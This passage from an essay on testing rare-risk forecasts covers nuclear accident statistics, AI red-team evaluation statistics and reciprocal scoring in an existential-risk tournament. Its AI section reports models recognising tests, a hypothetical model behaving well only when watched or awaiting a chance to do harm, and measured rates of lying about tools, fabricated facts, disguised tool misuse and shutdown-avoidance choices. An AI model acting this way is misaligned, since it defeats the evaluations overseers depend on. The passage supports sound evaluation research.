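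By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. If meltdowns occur independently at a constant rate λ, the number in T reactor-years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly n is

$$\frac{(\lambda T)^n e^{-\lambda T}}{n!}.$$

At 1 in 20,000, λT is 0.76, so the expected number of accidents is less than one. To find out how surprising the actual number is, add up the chances of that number and every higher one. The result depends heavily on what counts as an accident:

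| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least that many, at 1 in 20,000 | Same, at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4.2% | 20% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 0.11% | 2.0% |
| All commercial reactors with significant melting, Fukushima as one | 6 | 0.014% | 0.48% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 0.00014% | 0.019% |

The last column uses the usual upper limit for older plants. A regulator who counted three accidents could reasonably say the world's reactors might be meeting this limit, but one who counted eight would have to conclude they were not.

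Raju counts eight, and calls it incorrect to treat Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed their operating years to the total. That is right for calculating an average rate per reactor. But the Poisson formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so counting Fukushima once is safer for testing a prediction. This slightly favours the prediction, since there can't be more separate disasters than meltdowns, and means the 4.2% in the first row is, if anything, too high.

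It is less clear whether to count the three smaller accidents in Raju's list, which happened at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. In the 1969 accident, 50 kilograms of fuel melted, which falls well short of the widespread damage that a PRA predicts. Anyone who checks an assessment against the record first has to decide what counts as a hit, as the scorers of Finley's tornado forecasts did.

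Published estimates of the rate disagree for the same reasons. Siu and colleagues list five post-Fukushima estimates, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Kaiser counted three accidents and got about 1 in 5,000. Cochran first counted 11, including some at experimental reactors, and got about 1 in 1,250. A year later, Cochran dropped the questionable ones and got half that rate. Cochran's highest figure, 1 in 500, comes from dividing the three Fukushima meltdowns by the 1,900 reactor-years of plants with similar containments. All the estimates are 2 to 40 times the average US assessment.

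Manufacturers' predictions for new reactors are much lower still. Raju cites about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. Assuming that all accident rates are equally likely beforehand, and counting Fukushima once, Raju calculates a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million. This figure can't be taken literally, because the chance that the new reactors differ from the old ones is far greater. Raju replies that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time, and adds that the industry's own position in the debate over accident liability shows that it doesn't trust these predictions either.

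### Whether old reactors can test new ones

In the regulator's response to such comparisons, Siu and colleagues object that a world average ignores differences between reactors in design, site and operating rules, as well as the changes operators made after each accident. PRA results differ by more than a factor of ten among US plants alone. Siu and colleagues therefore consider PRAs a better basis for regulation than accident statistics, but they concede that a large gap between the two can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

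Separating old reactors from new ones changes the result. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, US plants accumulated 3,440 reactor-years from 1980 on without a core-damage accident. The chance of seeing no accidents over that period is 84% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, and still 32% at the world's historical average of about 1 in 3,000. The modern US record is therefore compatible with both the PRAs and a rate more than six times higher.

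Deciding which reactors to leave out after seeing where the accidents happened can bias an assessment. Anyone who excludes Three Mile Island as old, Chernobyl as Soviet and Fukushima as exposed to tsunamis will always be left with a group that looks safe. Exclusions are fair only if they rest on grounds known beforehand, and Fukushima's reactors had a type of containment that US plants also use. If the objection to pooling ruled out combining any plants at all, no assessment could be tested, because a single plant with an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 would need tens of thousands of years to show it.

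A falling accident rate does not necessarily mean a falling risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) examines 174 nuclear accidents and finds that costly ones became less frequent per reactor after the 1970s. Median damage also fell after Three Mile Island, by a factor of about 3.5, but the largest accidents became far worse relative to the rest. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946. Damage after Three Mile Island follows a Pareto distribution with a parameter of about 0.55, and a Pareto distribution with a parameter below 1 has no finite mean. Average past damage is therefore a poor guide to future damage, because it jumps whenever a new record accident occurs.

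The parts of an assessment are easier to check than the total, because pumps and valves of the same kind are roughly interchangeable and fail often. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of component failures generally agreed with the rates PRAs had assumed, and that studies of whole safety systems agreed reasonably well for four of the five types compared. So if PRAs are badly wrong, the errors are more likely to be in how they treat shared causes of failure and human behaviour, or in accident sequences they leave out.

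### How a near miss gets a score

The Lewis committee had recommended that analysts use the methods of WASH-1400 to study precursors, lesser events that remove some of the barriers to a meltdown without causing one. This would test more of the tree without waiting for a meltdown. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island (National Academies, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). The programme is still running, and its 2025 annual report came out in June 2026.

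In this method, the analyst changes the plant's PRA to match what happened and recalculates the chance of core damage. In the example above, suppose that outside power fails while one generator is out for maintenance. Both events have happened, so the analyst no longer multiplies by their probabilities. The conditional probability of core damage is the chance that the other generator is also unavailable (about 3.1%, including the shared cause) times the 10% chance that the crew doesn't restore power in time, which comes to about 3 in 1,000.

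The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a real event much like this one. On 6 February 1996 a transformer at the Catawba plant shorted out during a storm, and the plant lost outside power. A breaker then failed to connect one of the emergency generators, and the crew needed almost two and a half hours to close it. The event scored 2 in 1,000.

A broken safety system can also count as a precursor if nothing else goes wrong. The score is then the extra risk during the time that the system was out of action. If one generator in the example is broken for a month, the extra risk is

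$$\frac{0.05}{12} \times (0.031 - 0.0019) \times 0.1 \approx 0.000012.$$

Here 0.0019 is the normal chance that both generators are unavailable, including the shared cause. Anything that adds at least 1 in a million to the chance of core damage counts as a precursor, and a score of at least 1 in 1,000 makes it a significant precursor. The threshold for counting as a precursor is sometimes higher for events that began with a reactor shutdown. The NRC counted generator faults at Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick as precursors in its results for 2024.

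To find these events, a contractor screens the reports that plants must file and discards about 85% of them. NRC analysts examine the rest, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on each precursor they find.

Two near misses stand out. In March 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, which disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The NRC scores this event at 0.4. In March 1978, an instrument power supply failed at Rancho Seco, which cut off the main feedwater. Because of faulty readings, the operators believed that the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, still held enough water, so they were slow to open the emergency feedwater valves and the steam generators boiled dry. This event scored 0.3.

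### What the scores can test

Adding up the scores gives an estimate of how many meltdowns to expect from the near misses that occurred. If an assessment is right and the list of precursors is complete, this total should on average equal the number of meltdowns the assessment predicts. Wheatley and colleagues reason that the expected number of meltdowns is the sum, over all possible precursors, of the chance that each occurs times the chance of core damage if it does. The observed precursors are a sample of the possible ones.

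The WASH-1400 rate implied about 0.04 meltdowns in the United States up to the end of 1979. The scores for Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone add up to 0.7. Since scores are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a total averaging 0.04 has at most about a 6% chance of reaching 0.7. These two near misses are almost as strong evidence against the WASH-1400 rate as Three Mile Island, which had a 4% chance under that rate, and both happened at least a year earlier. But the NRC scored them only after Three Mile Island, so the warning was available in principle but nobody had calculated it.

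*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) was the first full tally of near misses. It selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 plant reports for 1969 to 1979, and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure, although about half of the estimate comes from Three Mile Island. According to the preface, the estimate might be 2 or 3 times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. If it was 100 times too high, the true frequency would be below the WASH-1400 figure.

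The result was controversial. An NRC memo, *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982), pointed out that it was not the agency's position, and that changes already required of plants should remove about 85% of the estimated risk. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) concluded that the scores were good enough to rank precursors but not to give an absolute frequency of core damage. The reviewers worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study, so the review was less independent than its title suggests. Their conclusion is still sound, because an error that affects all the scores equally does not change the ranking.

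The precursors are more reassuring for later years. Wheatley and colleagues use them to estimate a US core damage frequency of about 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year from 1980 on, with a range of 4 to 8 in 100,000. This is close to the PRA average of 5 in 100,000. It is also more precise than an estimate based on meltdowns. Siu and colleagues get a range of 1 to 80 in 100,000 from one accident in about 3,840 US reactor-years.

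### The same models do the scoring

Much of that precision comes from the PRA models. A precursor shows that the first steps towards a meltdown occurred, but the chance of the remaining steps still comes from a model. Suppose the crew in the example actually fails to restore power half the time, instead of a tenth of the time. The predicted core damage frequency and the score of every precursor that depends on the crew would then both be five times too low, so the prediction and the near misses would still agree.

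The scores also depend on judgement. For the first tally, the analysts assumed a 90% chance that a crew would repair a fault if it could do so quickly from the control room, and 50% if someone had to go to the broken equipment. Moving a fault from one category to the other changes its contribution by a factor of five, because the chance that it goes unrepaired is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. Counting every completed accident as certain, and every near miss at its probability, also makes the total too high. The NRC gives Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core melted, but Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve might have closed.

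Precursors can reveal paths to core damage that the models lack, if part of the path occurs and an analyst recognizes it. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers can still select such events, because the screening rules admit any event that in their experience could have led to core damage. But gaps in the models still weaken the scoring. The models did not all include earthquakes until 2017 or high winds until 2020, and in 2024 most still left out fires inside the plant, which caused the worst near miss on the NRC's list. Analysts have to estimate such risks from other sources, often without an exact figure.

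Some paths to a meltdown may leave no precursor until it is too late. Wheatley and colleagues say that every major accident had forerunners. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, 18 months before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. That forerunner looks obvious now, but it scores only 1 in 1,000. A flood that overwhelms every generator at once gives less warning. The 2011 tsunami flooded both Fukushima Daiichi and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. Daini kept one of its four outside power lines and avoided core damage. This near miss was a textbook precursor, but it came on the same day as the disaster at Daiichi.

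## AI safety tests that find nothing, and forecasts of rare model behaviour

Nuclear analysts can learn from near misses because something visibly went wrong, but AI auditors often see no failures. For example, an auditor sends a language model several hundred requests for something harmful, the model refuses them all, and the auditor reports a clean result, meaning that no harmful behaviour appeared. Companies cite such results as evidence that a new model is safe to release.

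### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

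This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful prompts, puts an upper limit of about 0.6%, or 1 in 174, on the harm rate. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Ruling out auditor B's figure of 1 in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, ten times as many as for auditor A's 1 in 1,000.

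The bound doesn't help a client choose between two rates that both lie below it. Suppose a company says that it has halved a model's harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Kaur compares how probable a clean result on 520 prompts is under each rate:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the test provided no evidence for either rate. A client who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44% probability, down from 50%.

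The number of clean tests needed to shift the odds by a given factor is roughly the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the difference between the two rates. It therefore grows tenfold whenever harm becomes ten times rarer. Kaur calculates it for a halved rate:

| Higher harm rate | To double the odds on the lower rate | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
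| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to a regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty for the first row but only enough to double the odds in the second. A and B are easier to tell apart because their rates differ by a factor of ten, but it would still take about 3,300 consecutive clean results to reach odds of 20 to 1 in B's favour.

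A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

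A fixed list of prompts is a weak test for rare harms because even an unsafe model handles nearly all of them safely. Kaur's formula also covers stronger procedures, such as a campaign in which an expert keeps changing tactics to get something harmful out of the model. Let h be the campaign's hit rate, here the chance that it succeeds against an unsafe model, and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign comes up empty, the likelihood ratio is

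$$\frac{1-h}{1-f}.$$

If a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unacceptable model (h) and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one (f), one empty campaign favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A passive list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to favour a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000 as strongly. If h and f are both 90%, the campaign breaks almost any model, and an empty one is no evidence. With h at 90% and f at 85%, even five empty campaigns provide less evidence than a single one with f at 10%. Kaur made these numbers up to illustrate that the value of an empty campaign depends on f as well as h. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore a poor measure of skill for ranking auditors.

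Counting clean results is no better, because an auditor whose tests never catch anything will have the most. The client needs both h and f. The auditor has to measure h by trying the procedure on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, for instance because someone planted a flaw in it. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The false-alarm rate, f, is harder to measure because that requires a model known to be acceptable.

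### Dependent tests and models that recognize them

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as only about 150 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, and counting it as 100 would badly overstate the evidence.

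The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is unsurprising because the tests imitate attackers, and they may well resemble real attacks. But a clean result on them does not limit how high the harm rate could be in ordinary use without some further assumption.

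AI auditors worry most about the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But an unsafe model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test would produce the same 520 clean answers as a safe model, and more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

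### How close a model comes to failing

Recording only whether the model refused loses information, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

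In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to make forecasts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour. Like the score of a nuclear precursor, this probability measures how close a failure came. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these will rise as the number of queries grows.

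They begin by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test query and converting it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough out its logarithm falls in a straight line:

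$$\ln S(\psi) = b - a\psi.$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries at deployment, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

$$\psi_n = \frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}},$$

where the second formula converts the score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁵ and the highest is 10⁻³, and that the line is fitted to these two points alone. From the tenth-highest query to the highest, a tenfold step in rarity, the exponent shrinks from 5 to 3, or to 60% of its size. Each further tenfold step along the line shrinks it by the same proportion, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10^−1.08, or about 8%. An auditor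 who took one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have reported no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query that elicits the behaviour about 8% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many, and compared the forecast with the actual highest. They also forecast two other quantities,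 and compared all three forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
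| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The typical error was a factor of 50, but errors varied widely. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, against 72% for the simpler method, so it usually erred on the side of caution.

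The method did better in a more realistic but smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do. Each model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the likelier one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the error rose to 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

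In all these experiments, the "deployment" consisted of more queries from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to refusals, or users who find new uses for a model.

### Cheaper estimates, and doubts about straight lines

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by altering a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

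They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. When they asked Phi-4 how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. Their estimates from a test set of 30% of the reworded requests were good predictors of the worst cases in the deployment set, which was the other 70%. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the test set, and a random split leaves rewordings of most requests in both.

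Extrapolating along a straight line is risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied forecasts of how often a model will do something at least once in k attempts. They note that a relationship can look straight in a small sample and bend later, when a term that was too small to notice begins to dominate. They got better predictions by fitting a distribution of success probabilities to the raw counts, and checked them against 10,000 attempts at each problem. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also finds that the success rate of repeated attacks does not follow a fixed power law. A line fitted to only ten points could easily give wrong forecasts for the same reason.

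In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare behaviour in stages. If each stage keeps the queries whose answers are in the most severe tenth and generates similar queries, three stages reach the worst 1 in 1,000 answers. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But their queries are artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

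Anyone who scores such estimates has to decide how bad it is to be too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper scoring rule with a setting for this. If q is the true probability and p the stated one, the penalty is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when an auditor states a probability of zero. Setting α to 0 gives half the squared error, and higher values penalise understatement more. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Under squared error, the penalty for stating 1 in 100 is 100 times the penalty for stating 1 in 10,000. With α at 2 and a negligible ε, the penalty for stating 1 in 10,000 is almost five times the penalty for stating 1 in 100. Since the rule is proper, auditors still have no reason to exaggerate. Parulekar and Liu found that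 the choice of α can change which estimation method ranks first, so a client should set it before seeing any forecasts.

### Marking a forecast within weeks

Testers rarely see a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations, but it occurs routinely when a model has millions of users. An auditor could forecast how often it will appear after a model's release and be scored within weeks. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers used the resulting rates as their forecasts. After the release, they applied the same grader to about 700,000 real conversations from the model's second and third weeks of use.

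They scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score and compared them with a simple baseline, the previous model's rate. Four of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
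| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Averaged over the 20 categories, the forecasts did no better than the baseline. But they beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and forecasts are most useful when rates change.

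The average score mostly reflects common behaviours. The score difference between forecast and baseline was over 70 times as large for fabricated facts as for extremism. Yet the sample contained about 30 extremist replies, enough to favour the forecast over the baseline by about 9 nats, and a client needs only about 3 nats for odds of 20 to 1. A client who cares about rare behaviours should therefore score each one separately.

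A sample of this size would easily settle the dispute between A and B, because it would contain about 700 failures if A is right and 70 if B is. About two failures are enough to separate auditors whose forecasts differ tenfold, so the sample could rank such auditors on behaviours as rare as about 1 in 330,000.

The team registered its first predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced them after the release, on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set had not beaten the baseline either. Competing auditors would have to submit their final predictions before the release. As with nuclear precursors, the forecast and its score also share a source of error. If the grader overlooks a behaviour both before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate.

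Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasting exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, with much larger errors for behaviours tied to long tasks and tool use. Auditors would still depend on the company to measure what happened after release.

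### Failures that volume cannot reveal

Old conversations are poor evidence about failures that depend on new abilities, even common ones. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, and advises matching the length of evaluations to that of real tasks. Extrapolation also fails for a model that waits for a rare opportunity to do harm. Its elicitation probability could be practically zero on every test query and close to 1 when the opportunity comes, so the ten highest test scores would not reveal the risk.

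Other failures are too rare for tests to find reliably. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. Real use would eventually reveal the rate, but only after catastrophes had happened. Some failures, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, could happen only once, so no amount of use would provide a frequency to score a forecast against.

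## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scoring forecasts that cannot be checked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked forecasters how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats were to cause a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Most of the forecasters will not live to see those questions settled, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the answers. The organisers therefore had to pay forecasters for something other than accuracy about extinction.

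### Who took part and what they forecast

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years, and 89 experts on the threats in question. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages between June and October. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's forecasts and arguments.

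The 172 questions covered events from the next few years to 2100. Participants could earn money by correctly forecasting nearer events that might lead towards extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. For distant questions, they could earn money by guessing what other participants would forecast. They could also earn money by persuading others with their arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction.

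The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, but the superforecasters still considered it the most likely cause of extinction, at 0.38%, against 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

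Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of paid argument.

The medians also depend on who took part. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement especially concerned about extinction risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The format of a question can also affect the answers. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

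### How reciprocal scoring works

The organisers rewarded forecasts about the distant future using reciprocal scoring, a form of peer prediction (paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's). *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast and loses money in proportion to the square of the error. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

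Suppose two teams of three forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The first team says 2%, 4% and 15%, and the second says 3%, 6% and 8%. The second team's median is 6%, so the first team's penalties are

$$(0.02-0.06)^2 = 0.0016,\quad (0.04-0.06)^2 = 0.0004,\quad (0.15-0.06)^2 = 0.0081.$$

The forecaster who said 4% gets the best score. If the true probability is 15%, the forecaster who correctly said so gets the worst score, and nobody ever finds out that they were right.

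Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have reason to report honest estimates under this rule if the other team is skilled and hard-working, because that team's median will be close to the truth, so the best guess at the median is the best guess at the truth. But they admit that other outcomes are possible, and give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of the three answers is stable, because once everyone has chosen it, nobody gains by being the only one to switch. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

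The XPT's experts and superforecasters had months to study each other's arguments, and their median forecasts for extinction still differed by a factor of six. This casts doubt on the assumption that careful people will arrive at the same probability of extinction.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the plan for such tournaments, proposes asking forecasters for both their own forecast on each distant question and their prediction of the other team's. Dissenters can then state their own view without losing money, but no payment depends on whether that view is right. The paper calls such scores a "silver standard" and advises caution. They deserve trust only where they reduce noise or bias in the forecasts, or predict something measurable.

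### A comparison with ordinary scoring

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, the oil price, temperatures and the number of earthquakes, giving a median and four other percentiles for each.

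The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They promised 100 dollars to the five people with the best Brier scores in one group, and to the five people in another whose forecasts came closest to those of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, five people won the same prize by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

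| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error over all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On median forecasts, the Brier and reciprocal scoring groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. Over all five percentiles, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). The two groups worked about equally hard, spending a median of 41 minutes under Brier scoring and 44 under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

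This is good evidence that a reciprocal prize can motivate people, but a weak test of whether they will report honestly. The reciprocal group read that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Its members seem to have believed this, because they did not guess the superforecasters' answers especially well. On seven of the ten questions, their typical median forecast was further from the superforecasters' than the Brier group's was, even though the Brier group had not been asked to predict the superforecasters. Forecasters who play for years and care about the money may learn to predict the panel's answers instead of the truth. The questions also came with links to historical data, which do not exist for human extinction.

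### Orthodox views and private knowledge

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who think everyone else is wrong, or who know something the others don't, will score higher by predicting the others' forecasts than by reporting their own beliefs.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. To deal with private knowledge, they propose large teams that share information freely. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article.

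The reply works for knowledge that is merely obscure. But if each of the other team's 50 members has a 1% chance of finding the article, the team misses it about 60% of the time. Even a member who finds it can hardly move the median without convincing many of the others. Safety auditors also often know things that an outsider has no chance of finding. The audits of AI companies that Brundage and colleagues recommend depend on access to non-public information, which reciprocal scoring would discourage an auditor from using.

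The reply about bias depends on what forecasters believe at the start. In a mathematical model that Karger and colleagues offer, a forecaster who reports f loses

$$\alpha (f-\theta)^2 + \pi (f-\bar f)^2$$

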